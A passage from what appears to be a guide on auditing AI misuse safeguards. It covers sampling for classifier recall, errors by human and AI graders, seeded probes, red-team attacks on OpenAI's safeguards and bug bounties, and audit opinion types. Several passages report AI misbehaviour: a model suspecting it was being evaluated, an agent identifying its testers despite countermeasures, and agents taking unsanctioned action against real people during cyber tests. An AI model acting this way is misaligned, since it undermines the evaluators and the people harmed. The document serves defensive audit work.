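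Weighting the sample too strongly by risk score can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with samples of 10,000, moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Very strong weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few items with low chances of selection dominated the estimate. Making the risk scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, though the estimates stayed correct on average.

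Version, route and language are also useful strata. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would include about 60 from the partner interface and, if 3% of conversations were in Portuguese, about 90 in that language. Even if the auditor found no violations in the sample, the upper limits on the violation rate would be 4.9% for the partner interface and 3.3% for Portuguese, compared with 0.1% overall. The auditor should set a minimum sample size for each group that matters.

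If violations were equally common before and after the chat model changed on day 121, showing 95% recall for each version would require reviewers to read 95,000 conversations per version without finding a missed violation. The partner interface has only 200,000 conversations, so reviewers could read a large part of them. If the classifier caught 120 violations there, missing seven would put its recall below 95%, and reviewers would have to read about 70,000 conversations to rule out seven or more misses. The company may not have realised how much reading it would take to prove that its claim holds "on each access route".

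Most auditors will probably design samples like these only rarely. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which covers audits of the American federal government, says auditors generally should consult a sampling specialist when they apply complex statistical concepts.

### Mistakes by human reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers always judge correctly. AS 2315 treats reviewers' mistakes as part of nonsampling risk, and notes that an auditor who fails to recognise errors would miss them even after examining every item.

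When violations are rare, reviewers' false alarms can outnumber the violations the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless conversations a violation. In a sample of 95,000, they will report about 95 false hits. If the classifier's recall is 95%, the same sample contains only about three missed violations. An auditor who scaled up the 95 false hits would estimate almost 10,000 missed violations and a recall of 38%, even if the classifier had missed none.

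The remedy is to have a second person, preferably a biologist, re-read every hit, about 100 conversations in this case. But both readers can make the same mistake if the company's examples of borderline requests are unclear.

Reviewers also overlook violations, and re-reading the hits doesn't find the ones they missed. If reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read, 95,000 clean readings support a recall of about 94%, and showing 95% recall takes about 119,000 clean readings. The auditor can measure the share they recognise by mixing known violations into the sample without telling reviewers which records they are.

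Pinterest's results suggest that one reviewer isn't enough. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers with policy specialists in two areas. Three reviewers voting together caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and their false-alarm rate was 1.9 points lower in one area and 1.3 points lower in the other. The single reviewer's false-alarm rate must therefore have been at least 1.9% in the first area, so the 0.1% in the example may be optimistic. But Pinterest's test items may have been harder than ordinary conversations.

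### AI models as graders

Using an AI model makes it affordable to read 95,000 conversations. Pinterest reports that labeling content with AI costs about 95% less per label than having people do it, and that AI can handle about 100 times as much content. An AI grader's reliability depends on the same two error rates as a human reviewer's, and these rates vary considerably between models.

The differences are visible in Dobi and colleagues' comparison of several 2026 models with a single human reviewer. The figures are percentage points above or below that reviewer's results:

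| Reviewer or grader | Violations caught, area A | False-alarm rate, area A | Violations caught, area B | False-alarm rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people voting | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three AI judgements voting | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

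In area A, Claude Opus 4.6 missed many more violations than the human reviewer but raised fewer false alarms. In area B, it did worse on both measures. An auditor therefore can't assume that a grader's error rates on one kind of violation will be the same for another.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting AI models that accept audio, also found errors in both directions when it checked an AI grader against human judgements of 500 replies. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). All 43 wrongly flagged replies began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. At that rate, the grader would wrongly flag about 13,000 of 95,000 harmless conversations. The real number would probably be lower, since most ordinary conversations don't concern anything dangerous.

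In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, several graders made the opposite error. Without examples in its instructions, a grader called Fanar missed about 14 violations for each compliant reply it wrongly flagged, or about 20 with different wording. Adding examples reduced the ratio to about five. Another grader's safety filter made it refuse to judge some replies, disproportionately those that broke the rules. An auditor of biology safeguards should expect this problem and have a human review every conversation the grader refuses to judge.

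According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI graders are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Help with a pathogen may look more like technical advice than a violent threat, so a grader that does well on violence could do badly on pathogens. The paper also found that reliability varied by language, which is another reason to measure a grader's errors separately in each relevant language.

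Having several graders vote helps but doesn't settle borderline cases. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five AI models with that of three people on 500 replies. The two votes agreed on whether a reply was harmful in 89.6% of cases. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements they analysed to borderline severity and only 12.8% to clear mistakes by the AI models.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

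If people also label some of the conversations, the auditor can use their labels to correct the AI grader's total. Let r be the share of true violations that the grader flags, f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, and v the true share of violations. The share that the grader flags is then

g = r × v + f × (1 − v), so v = (g − f) / (r − f)

Two epidemiologists, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

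Suppose an AI grader reads all 20,000 conversations that the classifier flagged and calls 39% of them violations. Without correction, this means the classifier caught 7,800 violations. People label 1,000 of the same conversations, and their labels show that the grader identifies 95% of violations and wrongly calls 15% of harmless conversations violations. The corrected share is (0.39 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 30%, which gives 6,000 violations.

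*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which an AI grader judged 1,000 items and people labelled 200. Confidence intervals based on the uncorrected results almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected interval must account for uncertainty in r and f as well as sampling error.

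Because of this extra uncertainty, the AI grader may add little to the human labels. In the example, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points using only the 1,000 human labels. With a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 15%, the grader would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on comparisons of chatbot replies and found that none was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels directly. On another benchmark, even the fairly small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

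The correction is much less useful for missed violations because they are so rare. Suppose an AI grader flags 114 of 95,000 conversations that the classifier did not flag, or 0.12%. The grader recognises 90% of violations, and people found 10 false alarms among 10,000 harmless conversations, so f is about 0.1%. The formula gives a violation rate of 0.022%, or about 2,200 missed violations, and a recall of 73%. But 10 false alarms in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate from 0.048% to 0.184%. At the lower end, the classifier missed about 8,000 violations and its recall is 43%. At the upper end, every hit could be a false alarm, and recall could be 100%.

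*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a test of a failure rate is more powerful with an AI grader than with human labels alone. In the example, the failure rate to test is 316 missed violations in 9,980,000 conversations. If the grader recognises 90% of violations, it can raise only about one false alarm in 44,000 harmless conversations and still meet the condition. That figure is approximate because the researchers warn that their method may lose precision when failures are rare.

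Having people re-read the 114 hits is much simpler. This removes the false alarms directly, so the auditor then needs to correct only for violations the AI grader failed to flag. Those are hard to measure because a grader tested only on violations the classifier caught may do well just because they were easy, while a request in code that the classifier missed may get past the grader too. The auditor should also test the grader on violations found in other ways, such as through complaints or account investigations.

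*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends extra human checks of replies near the border between safe and unsafe, where a small change in the grader's judgement can shift the measured failure rate considerably. These checks help auditors find unclear criteria, but labels from these replies alone exaggerate how often the grader is wrong in ordinary conversations. To correct the total, auditors need human labels for either a random sample of conversations or a sample weighted to account for each conversation's chance of selection.

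The auditor must also remeasure the grader's errors when the company changes its chat model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. He summarised each grader's accuracy as r minus f, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate model appear better, with high confidence. Likewise, if the auditor in the example measured a grader's errors only on conversations from before day 121, the correction could make the classifier appear to have improved with the new chat model when it had become worse.

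## Testing safeguards while the service is running

Records can only show how a safeguard handled the requests people sent. If nobody asked the example service in Vietnamese for help with a pathogen during the 180 days, the classifier's log doesn't show how it would have handled such a request, so someone has to send one to find out.

An auditor can add four kinds of test during the reporting window:

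| Test | What it measures | How often to run it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | Whether the safeguard responds on a particular route today | Several times a day on each route | Recognise the auditor's account and treat it more strictly |
| Repeat of a fixed test set | Whether the safeguard has become better or worse | Weekly, and after each change to the model, classifier or threshold | Train the classifier on the set |
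| Unannounced expert attack | How many hours skilled people need to get past the safeguards, and whether staff notice them | At least once per window, and after each new model | Warn the staff, or choose a weak team and give it a few days |
| Bug bounty, a standing reward for reporting weaknesses | Whether outsiders can find weaknesses nobody else thought of | Continuously | Pay little, exclude the weakest routes or reject valid reports |

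### Seeded tests

Suppose an auditor sends prepared requests, or probes, from a large pool through the live service, and a working classifier blocks 95% of them. One probe getting through is little evidence that the classifier has failed, because a working one lets through 1 in 20. If the tries are independent, the chance that three in a row get through a working classifier is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

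During the nine-day outage on the partner interface, 10,000 conversations went unscreened. If the auditor had sent one probe at a random time in every six-hour period on each route, the third probe after the classifier stopped would have arrived within 24 hours. The company could then have started repairs after at most about 1,100 unscreened conversations.

Some alarms will be false. Over 180 days the auditor sends 720 probes on each route, and about 36 get past a working classifier. The chance that three in a row get past at some point, causing a false alarm, is about 8% per route. Waiting for a fourth lowers that chance to about 0.4%, but the auditor may then need up to 30 hours, instead of 24, to detect an outage.

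The calculation fails if the auditor keeps sending the same text. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score is as likely to let a probe through three times as once, so each probe should be a new random draw from the pool. The auditor also has to record which safeguard stopped each probe. If the classifier is off, the chat model may still refuse, and an auditor who sees only the refusal will think everything is working.

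A few probes a day are much worse at finding small faults. If 1% of conversations on a route skip the classifier, the expected number of probes that get through in 180 days rises from 36 to about 43, an increase that is hard to tell from chance. If the auditor uses easier probes, and a working classifier blocks practically all of them, seven getting through would be strong evidence of a fault. But easy probes won't show that the classifier has become worse at recognising difficult requests, so the auditor needs both kinds.

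Even easy probes have little chance of finding a very rare fault. If one conversation in 100,000 skips the classifier, 720 probes have a 0.7% chance of including one that does. Seeded tests can't demonstrate anything close to the reliability that OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke considers necessary for biological risks. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" is sufficient.

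A company that wants good results, or an employee who wants to avoid extra work, could look for the auditor's account. A new account that asks only about pathogens is easy to spot. The auditor should open several accounts through the ordinary sign-up process before the audit window begins, use them for ordinary conversations too, and vary the payment details and the wording. Afterwards, the auditor can check in the log that the company used the same model, classifier and threshold for the probes as for everyone else's conversations.

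### Repeating a fixed test set

The example company already repeats a fixed set of prepared requests every week. Suppose the set contains 1,000 requests, and the classifier catches 990 of them on day 120. The company replaces the chat model on day 121, and on day 127 the classifier catches 880. Because the requests are the same, the company can see which 110 or more the classifier has stopped catching.

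The test detects the drop only if the requests go through the whole live service, because the drop is caused by how the new model phrases its replies. If the company saved time by feeding the classifier old replies from its files, the result on day 127 would still be 990.

Test results become less informative the more often a company reuses the same test set. Engineers who see 120 failures will want to fix them, and the quickest way is to train the classifier on those requests. The score then rises even if the classifier is no better at recognising new requests. OpenAI similarly warns that a high score on a public or reused test may come from memory, and advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks.

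To measure how much a classifier's results depend on the company having seen the test requests, the auditor can write a set of requests before the testing period starts and randomly split it into two groups, one the company may see and one it may not. If the classifier later catches 99% of the visible requests and 90% of the hidden ones, the random split makes it unlikely that the hidden ones were simply harder. Sending a hidden request through the live service records it in the company's logs, so the auditor needs a new hidden batch for each run, or 2,600 requests for 26 weekly runs of 100.

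### Expert attacks and bug bounties

During the audit window, experts can attack the service unannounced. Unlike prepared requests, they can adapt when the classifier blocks them, and they have time to learn from each refusal. The same is true of an attack before launch, but this one tests the service that customers are using. It also lets the auditor check whether a reviewer handled the escalated conversations within 24 hours and whether anyone suspended the attackers' accounts. Only one or two senior people at the company should know the dates, because reviewers who expect an attack will read more carefully.

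The time needed to break a safeguard varies a lot between people, so auditors should report the testers' skill as well as the hours they spent. If one expert needs 50 hours in February and another needs 20 in June, the safeguard may have become weaker, or the second expert may have been better or luckier. Using several testers each time makes the comparison more reliable.

The model may recognise the testers even if the staff don't. OpenAI described an Apollo Research test of GPT-5.5 in which high scores appeared likely to cause the model to lose abilities or not be released. The model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an evaluation in 52% of samples, compared with none in a version without that pressure. It still answered the questions correctly. Models that can use tools may discover more. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment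 had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this, and had inferred who one of its operators was. An expert attacking an agent should therefore use a setting that looks like an ordinary customer's.

A bug bounty brings in many more attackers, but a drop in reports is hard to interpret. If outsiders report six weaknesses in the first month and none in the fifth, the safeguards may have improved, or people may have left for a programme that pays more. The auditor should ask how many people took part, how long they worked, what the rules excluded and how quickly the company fixed what they found. Reading a sample of rejected reports would show whether the company was dismissing valid ones.

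The size of the reward also matters, because anyone who finds a jailbreak can sell it elsewhere. An unclaimed $1,000 reward is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong if a malicious buyer would pay $20,000.

### Repeated tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week through the two releases in July and August.

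AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. An auditor who tested only the classifier would have missed these, because the content never reached it.

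According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for its testers. Unlike real attackers, AISI could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and use models with some guardrails removed.

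This is good evidence that repeated testing improved the safeguards, but it doesn't show by how much. OpenAI did not publish the number of hours each successful attack took or the share of attacks that failed. Much of the work was also on prototypes before release, so it only partly tested a live service.

A second case shows the value of continuing to test after launch. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. After more analysis, CAISI combined them with another kind of attack and took control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

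OpenAI concludes that continuing collaborations can produce more than a one-off evaluation before release does. Both cases support this, though neither had a comparison team that tested only once.

Results from 2026 are harder to read as a trend. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 got past cyber safeguards, not the biological ones the institute had helped to strengthen the year before. Astra refused more often than an earlier model on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but this doesn't show whether either model's safeguards held up over months of use.

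An upward trend in how long a safeguard resists attack can also end suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that had resisted human experts for longer each month could have become much easier to break once this technique existed. Repeated tests would be most informative if the testers kept the same budget and definition of success each time, and reported separately what new techniques could do.

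### From attack effort to risk

When testers report how long the safeguards now take to get past, whether ten days or 90, the company still has to decide whether that is long enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. AISI also wants third parties, such as the operators of bug bounties, to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

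*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort an attack takes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

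For each tester, the developer records how many forbidden requests the tester has fulfilled after each amount of time. Let r be the number of answers a novice obtains, Q the number obtained per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r answers past the safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards only delay the novice, so that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

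For example, someone who needs 60 answers and could collect two a day without safeguards would take 30 days. If the safeguards add 90 days, the project takes 120. If half of the people who attempt it would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by 90%. If a new jailbreak then cuts the added time to 10 days, the project takes 40. If 40% of people would persist that long, eight times as many would finish as before the jailbreak.

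Clymer and colleagues use the model to estimate risk during deployment as well as before it. Testers keep attacking the safeguards and look for jailbreaks that other people have published or put up for sale. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a month was fast enough. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices need time to carry out an attempt.

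That result depends on finding the jailbreak quickly. If the developer tested only every three months, a jailbreak that appeared just after one test could remain undetected for three months, and repairs could take another. The developer would finish the repairs a month after the risk crossed the limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing, which could be a bug bounty.

They also try to stop the developer from fitting its safeguards to its own testers. In their example, the developer trains on the testers' requests only through its routine process for patching known jailbreaks. It tests account bans separately, since constant bans would leave the testers little time to attack anything else. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to that tester's total.

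Clymer and colleagues call the equation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate how many people would attempt the harm and how long they would persist. The method works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the developer could not respond in time. But if a company writes down its assumptions, an auditor can check some of them, such as that the company responds to each new jailbreak within a month.

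### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents and sells insurance for them. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the text of that month's release of the standard. The standard requires companies to appoint outside experts at least every three months to test for harmful outputs, answers outside the product's purpose, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. It also calls for adversarial testing, including jailbreak attempts, at least quarterly.

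The standard is less demanding about the most dangerous misuse. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, it requires companies to "implement or document guardrails". It also requires quarterly tests of any other high-risk outputs a company has listed in its own risk categories, so a company that lists help with pathogens would have to test for it. If a company doesn't list it, the standard sets no testing schedule specifically for that danger.

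Quarterly tests are also likely to miss short outages. A one-day test every 90 days has a 10% chance of falling within a nine-day outage. A company relying on AIUC-1 would still need its own daily probes.

The accounting firm Schellman says that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence and writes the report. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, sees a conflict of interest in AIUC's roles and compares it to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify.

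AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This argument is reasonable for ordinary losses, such as unauthorised refunds paid out by an agent, but weaker for a disease outbreak, which could cost far more than any policy would pay. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce false confidence across many companies at once.

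Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An auditor of AI safeguards should ask for all the quarterly results from the reporting period, including any that led to repairs.

### Safety and legal limits

AIUC-1 gives jailbreak attempts as an example of what a company's acceptable-use policy should prohibit, and an outsider who tries one without permission may lose their account or face legal action. The auditor therefore needs written permission covering the accounts, dates and kinds of request. For tests on the partner interface, the business that runs it has to agree too. If the company reports serious misuse to the police, someone outside the review team has to be able to identify the auditor's accounts before it sends a report.

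A test that gets past the safeguards can be dangerous, because the service may write instructions that nobody should have. For routine probes, the company and auditor can use harmless requests that they have set the classifier to treat as forbidden. These show whether the classifier is connected, but not how well it recognises dangerous requests. For more realistic attacks, only vetted testers should see the replies, and the company should restrict where it stores them.

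Agents add another danger because they can act on the outside world. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries during cyber evaluations. AISI also reported that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. Both reports concerned capability evaluations, and OpenAI notes that some such tests use weaker safeguards than the public product. Even so, an auditor should disconnect an agent from real systems before attacking its safeguards, although this makes the test less like the live service.

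The law also prevents testers from trying everything a criminal might. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to assess illegal ways of getting around identity checks. If testers report that they could not open a new account after a ban, they therefore need to state which methods they were not allowed to use.

Finally, the tests can distort the company's records. Four probes a day on each of two routes make 1,440 conversations in 180 days, of which the classifier would block about 1,370. If an auditor added these to the 6,000 real violations the classifier caught, the count of caught violations would be 23% too high and the estimated recall would rise. The auditor should keep a private list of the probes and remove them before calculating statistics about real users.

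### Using tests and records together

An auditor can't use the results of probes, the test requests it sends to the running service, as a measure of the classifier's recall on real conversations. The classifier may block 95% of the auditor's requests but only 60% of those from real attackers, who choose wordings that get past it. The auditor also can't learn from probes whether a manager approved each change to the classifier's threshold.

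The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents combines an audit with adversarial testing. According to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit against the standard, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

In the nine-day outage, the auditor would learn that something was wrong with the partner interface when three probes got through. The auditor could then check the configuration log for when the classifier stopped and who had changed the settings. Matching conversation numbers would identify every conversation the classifier had missed, and reviewers could read those conversations to find out whether anyone had obtained dangerous help.

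## Judging exceptions and wording the opinion

Suppose that the auditor of the example service has finished testing and has four findings:

- A software release on day 71 disconnected the classifier from the partner interface. The next release, on day 80, happened to reconnect it, and nobody at the company noticed the nine-day gap.
- Reviewers missed their 24-hour deadline in three of 60 sampled cases.
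- Staff ran the weekly regression test all 26 times, but only through the main app.
- The audit team read 3,000 conversations that the classifier had allowed and found no violations. The sample is too small to rule out a recall as low as 35%.

The outage and the late reviews are exceptions because in each case a control did not work as described. The weekly test ran as described, so its fault is in its design. The recall result reflects a shortage of evidence and doesn't show that anything failed.

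### Classifying an exception

Under the PCAOB's definitions, a missing control is a design fault. The outage was an operating fault in the screening control, but it lasted nine days because the weekly test did not cover the partner interface, which was a design fault. Telling staff to be more careful would not fix this. The test ran on days 71 and 78, and if it had also covered the partner interface, staff would have discovered the outage by day 78 at the latest.

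The auditor also asks whether an exception is isolated or systematic. KACR's *Auditing Handbook Glossary* (2009), from the Czech chamber of auditors, defines an anomaly as a deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of other deviations in the population, so anyone who wants to dismiss an exception must show that it is isolated. The auditor can match all 10 million conversations with the classifier's log to show that the outage happened only once. But if no step in the release process checks that the classifier is connected, any future release could cause another outage. The late reviews come from a sample, and if they involved three reviewers in three different weeks, the auditor has no grounds for calling them isolated.

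Besides the cause of each exception, the auditor considers intent, which the IAASB lists as a relevant factor. One reviewer who falsified the time of a decision would be more worrying than three who were slow.

Another control may limit the damage. The example service withholds its reply until a reviewer decides, so a late review keeps someone waiting but does not release a dangerous answer. During the outage, the only remaining barrier was the chat model's tendency to refuse. The PCAOB gives credit for a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent a material error.

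Finally, the auditor estimates the exposure. The partner interface carried 200,000 conversations in 180 days, so about 10,000 went unscreened during the nine-day outage. Across the whole service, the classifier caught 6,000 violations in 10 million conversations, or 6 per 10,000, which suggests about six violations during the outage. The actual number could easily be two or eleven by chance alone. It would also be higher if the classifier usually misses many violations, or if attackers sought out the unscreened interface. The classifier catches about 300 violations across the service in nine days. If a third of the people responsible had moved to the partner interface, about 100 violations would have occurred there.

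The audit team can replace this estimate with a count, because reading 10,000 conversations at one minute each takes about 167 hours. Suppose they find seven violations, and the chat model refused five of the requests and answered the other two with general textbook material. Seven violations give little sign that attackers had discovered the gap, but five refusals out of seven are not enough to treat the model as a compensating control.

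Under the PCAOB's rules, the severity of a fault depends on whether there was a reasonable possibility of a serious error, not on whether one occurred. This is the right approach for misuse safeguards too, since the company had no control over who used the partner interface during the week of the outage. The company therefore could not show that the outage was minor just by arguing that nobody got usable instructions.

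### The types of opinion

Auditors give an unmodified, or clean, opinion when the claims are correct in all material respects. This does not require perfection, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. Otherwise, under the IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000, the type of opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the effects spread:

| | Material, but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
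|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a failure | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claims "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the claims are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion.

The effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific parts of what the auditor examined, if they affect a substantial proportion of it, or if they concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, has the same three tests for financial statements.

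Under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls, a single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, so an auditor can't list a serious failure as an "except for" clause in an otherwise favorable opinion. But under the same rules, a developer whose classifier was off for nine days on a small route would get the same opinion as one that never switched its classifier on. The IAASB's categories suit AI safeguards better because they separate these cases.

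Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor can give a clean, or "unmodified", opinion despite the outage. This is allowed if the company admits the outage in its own statement and describes it properly, and the contract requires the auditor to give an opinion on that statement rather than on the safeguards themselves. The auditor then adds a paragraph drawing attention to the admission, so a reader who sees the word "unmodified" should still look for such a paragraph.

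### Materiality when the harm isn't money

The IAASB considers an error material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. Financial auditors usually express this threshold as an amount of money. In one of the IAASB's examples, materiality is 10,000 units and the auditor finds a possible error of 100, which would generally need no further work unless something else about it mattered. The method works because financial errors add up, so a hundred errors of 100 units are as large as one of 10,000. Dangerous answers don't add up this way, because a thousand answers about how bacteria grow may do less harm than one complete method for making a virus spread more easily.

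One solution is to judge safeguards by rates, such as 99.9% of conversations checked. The parties can agree on a target rate in advance, and the auditor can measure it. But a rate counts every miss equally, so a safeguard could meet the target while letting through the worst request.

Another option is to weight each miss by the harm it could cause. Suppose one service gives 1,000 trivial answers, each with a weight of 1, and a second gives five trivial answers and one catastrophic answer with a weight of 10,000. The first scores 1,000 and the second 10,005. If the catastrophic answer had a weight of 100, the second service would score only 105 and look much safer than the first. Nobody has the data to choose between those weights, so the company and auditor could pick the one that gave the result they preferred.

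A third approach is zero tolerance for named failures, such as giving a user complete instructions for a listed pathogen. Under this rule, a good average can't offset even one such failure. But an auditor can't prove that none occurred, since even after 95,000 clean readings there could still be about 316 missed violations. The rule also gives a company a reason not to look for failures, because finding one would prevent it from getting a clean opinion.

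The most workable choice is to combine rates for routine controls with a short list of named failures, and to fix both before the audit begins. The list should include events that the auditor can verify from records, such as an outage of more than an hour on any route. Any named failure the auditor finds is material, regardless of the rates. If there are no such findings, the auditor reports only having found none. Severity weights are still useful for deciding which conversations to read first.

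The outage is material by these standards, because the classifier missed 5% of the conversations on a route where the claim allowed 0.1%, and it was off for nine days instead of an hour. Severity weights alone would have made the outage look trivial, since the two answers that got through were harmless.

### The opinion on the example service

The auditor should give no conclusion on recall and a qualified opinion on the controls. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on different parts of the subject, and the evidence for these two parts differs greatly.

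The company claims a recall of at least 95% on each route, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 35% to 100%. An "except for" clause would understate the problem, because most readers want to know whether the classifier recognises dangerous requests. In the weekly test, the classifier caught 990 of 1,000 prepared requests before the company replaced the chat model on day 121, and 880 afterwards. This drop adds to the doubt but doesn't prove that recall fell below 95%, because the prepared requests are not a sample of real ones. The auditor should still report it next to the disclaimer.

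The evidence supports a qualified opinion for readers interested in the whole service. Three of the four controls had a problem, which is an argument for an adverse opinion. But the outage and the gap in the weekly test affected only the partner interface, which carried 2% of the traffic, and the late reviews released no dangerous answers. The auditor also matched every conversation on the main app with a classifier score. For the partner's own customers, the coverage claim is false, and an auditor reporting only to them should give an adverse opinion.

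If the contract allowed only one conclusion covering all the company's claims, the auditor should disclaim it, because recall makes up half of those claims. ISAE 3000 would still require a clear description of the outage.

Other evidence would lead to a different result:

- If one of the 10,000 unscreened conversations contained complete instructions for a listed pathogen, the opinion on the controls should be adverse.
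- If the classifier had also been off for days on the main app, the failure would be pervasive and the opinion adverse.
- If a larger sample, planned in advance, showed that fewer than 10% of reviews were late, the late reviews would no longer need an "except for" clause.
- If the audit team had found two violations in the 3,000 allowed conversations, the opinion on recall should be adverse. With a true recall of 95%, a sample that size would contain two or more only about 0.4% of the time.

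A small sample can therefore disprove the recall claim, even though supporting the claim takes about 95,000 clean readings. One violation would not be enough to disprove it, because a classifier that just met the claim would produce at least one about 9% of the time.

### What the report has to state

A reader needs to know which routes, dates and versions the opinion covers, and which claims the auditor did not test. ISAE 3000 also requires the report to identify the criteria and the level of assurance, summarise the work, and keep recommendations separate from the conclusion. An auditor who reports with a symbol must make the written report readily available alongside it, so a company can't rely on a badge alone.

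If the auditor could not see some records, the report should name them and give the reason. Not every refusal affects the opinion, because under ISAE 3000 there is no scope limitation if another procedure provides enough evidence. For example, if the partner won't supply its own message counts, the auditor may be able to check the company's figures against billing records.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite auditing standards in support. The IAASB does treat a refusal as evidence. But under ISAE 3000, the auditor responds to missing evidence by qualifying the opinion, disclaiming it or withdrawing, and does not conclude that the control failed. This is more defensible, because a company may refuse for bad reasons unrelated to any failure. The auditor should report the refusal alongside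 the conclusion so readers can draw their own inference.

The PCAOB tells auditors who disclaim an opinion not to list the tests they performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. In the example, the number of conversations read is worth including because it explains why the auditor reached no conclusion, but it should come after the words "no conclusion".

The public version of the report may leave out details that would help an attacker. Whoever removes them, the report should state what kind of material is missing and whether it bears on the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

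### Using an April-to-September opinion in October

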